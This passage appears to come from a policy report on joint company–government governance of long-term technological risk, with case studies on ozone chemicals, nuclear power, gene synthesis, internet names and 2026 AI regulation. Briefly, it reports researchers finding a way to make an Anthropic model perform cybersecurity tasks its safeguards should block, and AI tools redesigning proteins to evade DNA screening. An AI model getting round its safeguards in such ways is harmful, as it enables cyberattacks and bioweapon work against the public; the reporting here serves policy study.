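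Either method would give the groups a better claim to legitimacy than selection by a ministry or a company. A group that campaigned for future generations might also win many vouchers, since many people say in surveys that they favour prevention. But it would still depend on the generosity of people who won't bear the later harm.

### A third party with full access

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture is "tripartism", which makes a public interest group a full third party alongside the company and the regulator. The group would have all the regulator's information, a seat at its negotiations with the company, and the same right to take the company to court. Unions already did something similar for workplace safety in most Australian states, where elected representatives could accompany inspectors and question them afterwards.

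If an independent group could take a company to court, the company would have to win over both the group and the regulator. Suppose weaker enforcement is worth $5 million to a company, and capturing a regulator takes $2 million of lobbying, so capture is profitable. With two such groups, each as expensive to win over as the regulator, the total would rise to $6 million and capture would lose money. Some campaigners would refuse any offer, and rivals could expose and replace a group that sold out.

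Braithwaite (2005) later extended the idea in *Responsive regulation and developing economics*. Business customs can shape the law, state regulators check abuses in self-regulation, and campaign groups and social movements should watch both.

Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that their case for tripartism was purely theoretical. They also limited it to enforcing rules that a legislature has already settled, and accepted that it fails when the weaker party has no power or information of its own. Wider rule-making would need to include more than one public group. Planning for a new technology mostly means writing new rules, so their argument doesn't cover the whole task.

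Another worry is that campaign groups may prefer a public fight to a useful compromise. Scholz found that enforcement did less to prevent injuries in American states where workers were more involved in safety regulation. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which poor enforcement may have caused. Ayres and Braithwaite think groups are often combative because they have been excluded, and leaders who can't deliver real gains to their members have to offer symbolic victories instead.

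Other critics are less hopeful. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, so their remedies are unlikely to make regulation serve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that collaboration is likely to be stable only under narrow conditions. At a minimum, the issues must be local, the groups must be willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups must be able to exclude fringe groups.

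Transformative technologies rarely involve only local issues. When experts disagree about the danger, excluding fringe views is risky because a minority may be the first to recognize it. Full access to information is also a problem, since the details that reveal how dangerous a pathogen is could help someone make it. The third party might need security clearance, which would let the state decide who watches it.

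### Whether two short-sighted actors can plan far ahead

If a company and a government both plan for the short term, governing together won't make them plan for the long term. A company under pressure to raise this year's profits and a minister who faces an election next year could easily agree on a weak rule. The company would save money, the minister could announce a success, and any harm would fall on people who had no part in the deal.

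This objection is strong when the obstacle is impatience, but weaker when it is competition. A company may be willing to spend money on safety but fear that rivals will undercut it. A rule that binds those rivals removes that fear without making anyone more patient. Companies that have paid to comply may then defend the rule against repeal, because repeal would help rivals that had not yet paid. Their support can help good precautions last, but it can also protect outdated ones.

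Impatient people can also carry out a long-term plan if someone turns it into duties with near deadlines, as Finnish officials did with TVO's five-year licence.

Cooperation can require little patience in Scholz's game, where a company needs to give next year a weight of only 0.5 to keep cooperating. A company that discounts at 7% gives it about 0.93. But it should multiply that weight by the chance that the regulator will still be there and willing to punish it. If it puts the chance at 60%, the result is 0.56 and it still does better by cooperating. At 50%, the result falls to 0.47 and it does better by evading.

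In this example, doubt about the regulator's future does more damage than the company's financial impatience. Slow detection matters too. If evasion takes ten years to discover, each round of the game lasts ten years, the discount rate alone lowers the weight to 0.51, and a slight doubt about the regulator is enough to make evasion worthwhile.

Short-sighted companies and officials can follow a far-sighted rule, but they have little reason to write one. The long-term aim has to come from others, such as a legislature acting after a disaster or voters who care about prevention.

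### When the argument holds

The argument holds only if the state can act against the companies' wishes. The state needs its own technical staff, with direct access to the technology, because officials who know only what companies tell them can't judge whether a promised precaution works. It also needs a penalty the companies fear and a budget they can't easily persuade politicians to cut. Without these, a joint arrangement mostly gives companies an official way to influence the rules.

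At least one body appointed by neither the company nor the ministry should see the evidence and be able to go to court. The legislature should set a limit on acceptable risk, much as it sets the aim for an independent central bank, while companies help work out how to stay below it. The legislature also has to turn that limit into duties that inspectors can check every year or two.

Whether regulators start with persuasion or punishment must depend on the harm. Tit for tat lets a company cheat once before the regulator responds, which is tolerable for sulphur pollution but could be disastrous for an engineered pathogen. If the damage would be irreversible, companies should have to prove that a step is safe and get permission before taking it. In those cases, regulators can start with persuasion only for lesser duties, such as keeping good records.

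Finally, the rules have to be enforceable against everyone who could cause the harm. A state can license a few power companies whose reactors can't move. But if a developer can take its staff and equipment abroad, the state needs an agreement with the countries that might receive them, or control over something the developer can't operate without.

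## Results of joint governance in four industries

Companies and states have jointly governed chemicals, nuclear power, gene synthesis and the internet, with very different results. The clearest success is the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that led the world to stop using almost all ozone-depleting chemicals.

### The Montreal Protocol

For decades, manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays and make foam. The gases were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, and that one chlorine atom could destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. One of the most common CFCs lasts more than a century in the air, so the harm would continue for generations after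 people stopped making it.

*The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) describes the protocol as the first global environmental agreement on a problem that was still only theoretical. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999 and gave developing countries more time.

Governments passed laws on CFCs, and companies supplied the substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that thirteen CFC producers pooled their safety tests of substitute chemicals. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes, so politicians relied on the companies to say what was technically possible. This gave the companies a lot of influence over the timetable.

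The World Trade Organization's guide to the treaty, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*, explains how members enforce it. Members banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, giving them a strong reason to join. Members must license imports and exports and report their figures every year. A committee deals with countries that miss their targets, mostly by helping them catch up. A fund helps developing countries pay for the change. Every country had ratified the treaty by 2009.

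Members can also tighten the rules quickly. A two-thirds vote, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, can speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it. Members used this procedure to replace the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. DeSombre thinks governments could not have negotiated such strict rules at the start. Starting with modest limits and tightening them as evidence arrives is a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma if the harm builds slowly enough to leave time for it.

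Countries have phased out almost 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs also trap heat, and the assessment estimated that the treaty will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with an extreme case in which CFC use kept growing by at least 3% a year.

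The ozone layer is recovering slowly and unevenly. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes its size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 levels.

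The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products. Scientists had assumed that about 0.5% of these leak, but Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6% do, a rate that could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years.

Scientists discovered at least one large breach of the rules by measuring the air directly. Because the banned gases spread around the world, a country can't easily hide its emissions by falsifying its reports. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially.

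### Why DuPont changed sides

The US chemical company DuPont made half of the CFCs sold in the United States and about a quarter of those sold worldwide, and it opposed limits on them for a decade. In the 1970s it promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they threatened health, but it argued that the evidence was too weak. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop production.

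DuPont's own explanation, which Glas gives in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, is that it followed the best available science. This fits the 1988 decision fairly well. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reports that three weeks before the announcement, the company's chairman had refused to halt production. An international panel then reported that ozone had already fallen by as much as 3% over populated parts of the United States and Europe.

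Scientific evidence explains the 1986 decision less well. British researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused it. DuPont's scientists ran their own models in 1986 and found that, under almost every assumption, continued growth in CFC production would thin the ozone layer. But similar warnings in the 1970s had not changed the company's position.

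Another explanation is that DuPont had a replacement ready and wanted a law that would force customers to buy it. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, argues that the industry always meant to control the market for replacements. But DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and in 1988 company officials said replacements for key uses were at least five years away. Smith (1998) found in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy* that spending on substitutes did not reach the company's usual rate of research spending until 1988, after governments had signed the treaty. Smith's timeline also has the CFC patents expiring in the 1940s, which conflicts with the suggestion that DuPont lost interest in CFCs because its patents were expiring.

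*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts more weight on profits and expected regulation. A 1978 US ban on most CFC aerosols had left American producers with too many factories and thin profits. By 1986, a senior manager in DuPont's CFC business thought strict new US rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would at least bind DuPont's European competitors too.

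A treaty would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. No customer would pay that while CFCs were still available. If the law halved the quantity sold but the price rose fivefold, the industry's revenue would be two and a half times as high. Most customers could afford the increase because CFCs were a tiny part of their costs. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $2, a substitute at ten times the price would add only $18.

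Expected regulation probably explains the 1986 decision best, because a law had become more likely by then while the substitutes had hardly improved. But the three causes are hard to separate, since the ozone hole made regulation likely and DuPont's earlier research gave the company reason to think it would beat its rivals to a replacement. This is an unusual case of the shadow of hierarchy because the leading company expected to gain from the law it feared.

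DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning their circuit boards with water or stopped cleaning them, Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs, and regulators restricted some substitutes because they also damaged ozone. Even so, the CFC industry could change more easily than most, because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production and they also developed many of the replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the same approach would work for climate change, where the costs of prevention fall heavily on particular industries.

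### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the plant's operators misunderstood what was happening. Little radiation escaped. Staff at a plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on to them.

Before the end of the year, the US power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect one another's plants. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches people work, interviews them and grades the plant. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

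The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident could turn the public against every reactor in the country. The companies also share some financial risk, because US law makes the owners of all the other reactors contribute if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

The state licenses plants, fines them and, if necessary, closes them. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and the top executives left. Pressure from other companies worked much better once the regulator had shown that it would close a plant.

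The average US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from 56% to almost 90% of the maximum possible. No US power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. These results were not all due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident and owners earn more from a reactor that runs reliably. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the problem.

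INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. A campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, but lost in a federal appeals court in 1992. The public therefore has to trust the companies and the regulator, without the independent third party that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the US company Union Carbide ran the plant. Canadian chemical companies responded by starting the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main US trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988.

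Members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, worker safety, transport and emergency planning. The state had no formal role, so this was self-regulation, although the companies hoped to avoid stricter laws. In the programme's early years, the US association did not require outside inspections or expel anyone for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme with official US data on factories' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Companies with higher emissions for their type of business were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, companies could benefit from the reputation of membership while doing little to earn it.

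Later research by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found mixed effects. They estimated that Responsible Care raised toxic pollution at members' plants by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it, but found that it also made accidents much less likely. One plausible reason is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while routine emissions rarely do, so companies have a reason to press each other about accidents, much as nuclear operators do. The US association began requiring outside audits in the 2000s, after the period that King and Lenox studied.

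### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order and post it to customers, who use it for purposes such as developing drugs and vaccines. Somebody could also order the genes of a deadly virus and assemble them. In 2016, Canadian researchers rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature, from DNA they had bought by post for about $100,000.

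Leading DNA synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and investigate the customer if they find a match. They say they account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and keeps the official list of dangerous organisms that companies screen for. Membership is voluntary, and a company that doesn't screen can sell DNA a little faster and more cheaply.

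This cost advantage may grow. The price of DNA has fallen from several dollars a letter around 2000 to less than ten cents, but an expert still has to review each suspicious order, so screening can take up a larger share of the price. Other gaps in screening include very short pieces of DNA and machines that let laboratories make their own.

Even companies that screen orders can miss a dangerous one. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The orders were legal, and turning the pieces into a virus would have taken considerable skill. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Suppliers updated their software, which then caught about 97% of the redesigned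 proteins most likely to work.

The US government has tried to promote screening through conditions on research funding, as it did with the guidelines that followed Asilomar. A 2024 policy required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, starting in spring 2025. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and two US senators, Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, introduced a bill with the same aim in early 2026. Britain issued voluntary guidance in 2024.

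Nobody is known to have carried out an attack with mail-order DNA, but such attacks would probably be rare even without screening, so the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that screening works.

### The internet's names and the Internet Governance Forum

Computers can find each other on the internet because everyone uses the same list of names and addresses. The network could split if two organisations gave out the same name, or if a government changed the list to cut off an opponent. Since 1998 a Californian nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), has coordinated the list.

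Companies, engineers, internet users and governments all help to make ICANN's policies. ICANN's board can reject governments' advice, but it needs a 60% vote to do so when the governments all agree. ICANN enforces its policies through contracts, and a company that breaks its contract can lose the right to sell or manage domain names. The US government supervised part of ICANN's work until 2016, when it handed over responsibility to ICANN and the groups that take part in it.

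ICANN has real power over a narrow subject. The Internet Governance Forum, which the United Nations set up in 2006, has almost the opposite design. Anyone can take part, and the participants discuss everything from online crime to internet access in poor countries, but the forum can't make binding decisions.

At a conference in São Paulo called NETmundial, 1,480 people from 97 countries agreed on principles for governing the internet. In 2014, ICANN, the World Economic Forum and Brazil's internet steering committee launched the NETmundial Initiative to put those principles into practice. They planned a council of 25 members and gave themselves permanent seats, which critics compared to those on the UN Security Council. The Internet Society, whose members include many of the network's engineers, refused to join. The organisers dropped the permanent seats but never won back enough support,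 and the initiative closed in 2016.

The dispute shows how much legitimacy depends on the choice of members. The initiative had money and the support of the US and Brazilian governments, but the people it was meant to represent had not chosen its leaders. The UN forum has lasted longer, perhaps partly because nobody sees it as a threat. In December 2025, at the end of a 20-year review, the UN General Assembly made the forum permanent but gave it no power to make binding rules.

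ICANN has kept the internet on a single list of names while the number of users has grown from fewer than 200 million to about 6 billion. Its record on protecting the public is harder to judge. In 2019 it removed price limits on web addresses ending in ".org", which many charities use, although almost all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed the change. The next year, after California's attorney general urged it to refuse, ICANN blocked an investment firm's $1.1 billion purchase of the organisation that manages those addresses. Public comments probably have more influence when somebody with legal power takes the same side.

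### MSI Integrity's review

In 2020, the research organisation MSI Integrity published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives that set international standards for companies. Most dealt with human rights or the environment in industries such as clothing, farming and mining. MSI Integrity concluded that such initiatives can be useful for discussion and building trust, but don't reliably detect abuses, hold companies to account or compensate victims. Only 13% of the initiatives included the people affected, such as workers or local communities, in their governing bodies.

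Critics replied that many of these initiatives exist because governments had failed to pass or enforce laws, so the fair comparison is with weak regulation, not an ideal system. They also objected that the review relied heavily on the initiatives' design and gave less weight to changes in factories and mines. Both objections are reasonable, but a lack of good evidence about results is a problem for an initiative that has had ten or twenty years to collect it. The review's findings also fit what happened with Responsible Care, whose members kept their good name whether or not they improved.

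### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Enforcement | Cost of complying | Number of firms | Visibility of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | National laws, trade limits and air measurements | High for producers, low for most customers | Few large producers | High after 1985 |
| Nuclear power | Inspections, insurance and the NRC | High, partly repaid by greater reliability | A few dozen | High for accidents |
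| Responsible Care | Very weak before outside audits | Moderate | More than 100 US members | High for accidents, low for routine emissions |
| Gene synthesis | Mostly voluntary | Low per order, but a disadvantage against rivals | Many, in several countries | Almost none before an attack |
| Domain names | Contracts and control of the shared list | Low | Thousands | High if addresses stop working |

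The clearest difference between the stronger and weaker cases is enforcement. CFC producers faced national laws, nuclear operators could lose their licences, and companies that sell domain names could lose their contracts. Chemical companies risked very little if they ignored the early Responsible Care codes, and DNA suppliers risk very little by staying outside the consortium.

Joint governance depends more on whether careful companies lose business to careless ones than on how much it costs to comply. Nuclear safety is expensive and screening a DNA order is fairly cheap, yet the nuclear industry has the stronger system, so a low cost is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Montreal Protocol removed most of the careful companies' disadvantage by binding competitors everywhere, and nuclear operators can't escape US regulation by moving a reactor abroad.

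Monitoring is easier with a small number of firms, but ICANN can work with thousands of companies because they all need the same list of domain names. Dangerous technologies may sometimes have a similar bottleneck, such as a material or machine that only a few suppliers provide. However, domain names are an easy case because almost every company benefits from keeping a single list, while a company can often benefit from skipping safety work.

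Visible harm prompted action. Politicians responded to the ozone hole, and power companies began inspecting each other because of Three Mile Island. Neither event was a global disaster, so there was still time to respond. Gene synthesis may not allow that time, because the first clear sign of failure could be an epidemic.

### How much these cases can prove

Five cases are too few to show how much each of these four features matters. Even if every feature were simply present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five. The Montreal Protocol and nuclear power both had strong enforcement, fairly few firms and an alarming event that made headlines. Any one of these might have mattered most, or they might have worked only in combination.

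The cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. Researchers write about a treaty that saved the ozone layer, while a joint committee that met for three years and achieved nothing may leave little record. Choosing cases after the results are known can make joint governance look more successful than it usually is. The judgements could also change, since one serious reactor accident would make INPO's record look much worse, even if its inspections had prevented several others.

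Evidence from within one case is sometimes stronger than a comparison between cases. King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care with nonmembers over the same years. DuPont's history allows a weaker test, in which the order of events counts against some explanations, such as that the company already had a replacement ready to sell.

A few cases can also disprove a general claim. DuPont's support for the Montreal Protocol shows that companies don't always resist regulation to the end, and Responsible Care shows that a public promise isn't enough to make an industry cut its pollution faster. But none of the successes involved a danger that depends mainly on what customers choose to do with a product. Among the five cases, that is the main danger only in gene synthesis, where controls are still mostly voluntary.

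## Joint governance of artificial intelligence

Some rules for advanced AI bind only the companies that promised to follow them. Others are laws, which regulators in Europe and several US states can enforce with fines. Since June 2026, the US federal government has also blocked or delayed some models without publishing the rules it uses to decide. These differences matter for long-term risk because a company can drop an unenforced promise as soon as keeping it becomes expensive.

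### Voluntary commitments from Seoul to Washington

In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set limits on how dangerous the company's models could become. If a company couldn't keep a model's risk below those limits, it promised not to develop or release the model.

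METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for Paris and finished it six months later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before the model's safety report, and 60 British legislators accused the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Companies have found it easier to continue publishing than to honor their promise to pause. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause in February 2026. Both companies could change their limits because they had set them themselves.

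President Trump and six companies signed a newer set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor would check it again, and each company's independent board committee would make sure the company fixed any problems.

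The outside auditor is an improvement on what was agreed in Seoul, at least on paper. But the accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. An auditor whom the company picks and pays has a reason to be lenient. None of the four measures obliges a company to stop, whatever the auditor finds. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

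### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations could do so. The developer must test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

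The act describes these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a code of practice with the details. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups, and the European Commission published the final text in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the code, but they must obey the act either way. Those that sign can show that they obey the act by following the code, while those that refuse must show it by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission.

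Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

This form of co-regulation carries substantial penalties. From August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could therefore be fined $1.5 billion. Most safety work would cost far less than that, so the fines give developers a financial reason to do it well, provided that the Commission has staff who can judge its quality.

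### The shutdown of Fable 5

The US federal government has relied on the president's powers instead of a new law. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a framework for reviewing the most advanced models. Under the framework, companies could choose to give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly states that it creates no licensing requirement, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October.

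Ten days after signing the order, the administration took the much harsher step of using export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, against two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes' notice. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

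Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had reportedly found a way to make Fable 5 perform cybersecurity tasks that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other models on the market could already perform the same tasks, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. An anonymous White House official described the order as a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. The government did not disclose a specific threat, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

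The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would be available only to approved US organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private, so other developers can only guess what the government would want from them.

Conner argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) had reached the same conclusion in June, while OpenAI was waiting for approval to release GPT-5.6. Under a licensing system, a company normally needs permission before it acts and faces consequences if it acts without permission. The June order doesn't require permission. But after 12 June every developer knew that the government could take a model off the market within hours, so an invitation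 to share the next one was hard to refuse. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government had asked it to.

Ordinary licensing at least has published criteria, but in October Conner found that the framework was still secret and that it was unclear which models it covered. This secrecy makes it harder for companies to prepare, since they can't build a model to meet a standard they haven't seen. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the usual rulemaking process.

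The government showed that it could act quickly against a company's wishes, a power that voluntary schemes lack. But the Commerce Department moved in a single day from persuasion to near the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. A future president could abandon the approach just as fast, which is why the Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass a law.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

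Several states have passed laws while Congress has debated. California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it, which effectively makes the main publishing promise from Seoul compulsory. These developers must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

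New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and has similar requirements, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. In July 2026, Illinois passed what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits will begin in 2028.

The fines are small. A first violation in New York can cost a company up to $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about eleven minutes. If a safety measure cost $10 million, a company that cared only about money would skip it even if it was certain to be caught. These laws probably depend more on companies' fear of embarrassment than on fines, and on the chance that a broken promise in a published framework will help somebody sue.

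State AI laws may not survive. Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge them in court, and some members of Congress want to override them. Sunil (2026) reports in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that Anthropic asked Congress in June to leave the state laws alone unless it passed a rigorous federal law on catastrophic risks.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

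A good recent example of companies and a government handling a long-term danger together is the effort to replace the codes that protect the internet. Many of these codes rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers would take far too long to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that multiply to give a known number. Experts have long expected quantum computers to solve some of these problems eventually. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published "post-quantum" replacements that rely on different mathematics.

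On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in some of the cryptography now in use. The flaws do not affect NIST's new standards, and the companies do not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Before the announcement, the companies had reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

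*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government. They told the NSA that their models were improving much faster than expected at the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

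The companies are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anthropic had been more open about other findings. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on one proposed post-quantum scheme and on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. In November it published theoretical work on the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards, after sending drafts to outside cryptographers, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Neither set of results threatened systems in use. Anthropic seems to have withheld only the findings that attackers might exploit.

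### What the NSA asked for

The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause this research, or to leave it to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei could not determine whether every company complied. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) describes a Reuters report that all three complied, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's since November.

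The NSA is considering stricter measures, according to the same report. These include requiring security clearances for people at AI companies who do sensitive cryptographic work, letting the agency see important findings before anyone else, and limiting commercial models' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these proposals would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

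Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts that discoverers should sometimes keep an attack secret while others repair the damage. But she objects to slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed. She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain a mathematical discovery, so a pause might only let an adversary find it first. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.

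A much older case supports both sides. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack codes, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. The secret lasted about 16 years, until academics found the method themselves and published it in 1990. In 2026 two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that secrets of this kind will not last nearly as long now.

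The strongest reason for a pause is that any attack a company finds could be stolen. VandeHei reports that US intelligence officials worry about China in particular. If American companies are well ahead, stopping early could keep anyone from having the attack for a while. That delay is useful only if people replace the old codes in the meantime. A short pause with a published end date would fit this purpose, but none of the reports mentions an end date.

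### Who knew, who decided and who was absent

The companies supplied most of the foresight. They chose to test their models for this ability before release, and told the government about results that were bound to draw unwelcome attention. The NSA, which probably has the best codebreakers of any government, could check the claims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also checked them. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* quotes the centre's technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, describing the discovery as new and valid.

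Authority is less clear. The NSA can set rules for the US government's most sensitive systems, but it asked the companies to pause and did not publicly order them to. After what happened to Fable 5, the companies had good reason to agree. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models much more closely than the public knows, that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several of them, and that this resembles a secret regulatory regime. VandeHei nevertheless considers it smart and proactive, which may well be true, although nobody outside can check.

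Most of the people who depend on the codes had no part in these decisions. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that the head of the internet security company Cloudflare, who was briefed but could not share the details, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most common types of code, were affected. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, complained to readers of The Block and others about having to base decisions on "whisper networks". Banks, hospitals and most foreign governments were in a similar position.

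Some secrecy was unavoidable, because describing the flaws precisely could help attackers exploit them. But the government could tell the public more about the process without revealing the mathematics. For example, it could publish how long a pause may last and who can appeal against it. It could also let a few independent cryptographers see the findings and report on whether the secrecy is still justified. The NSA is a poor choice to make that judgement alone, because it also breaks codes and could benefit from an undisclosed weakness.

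### Company lobbying and government pressure

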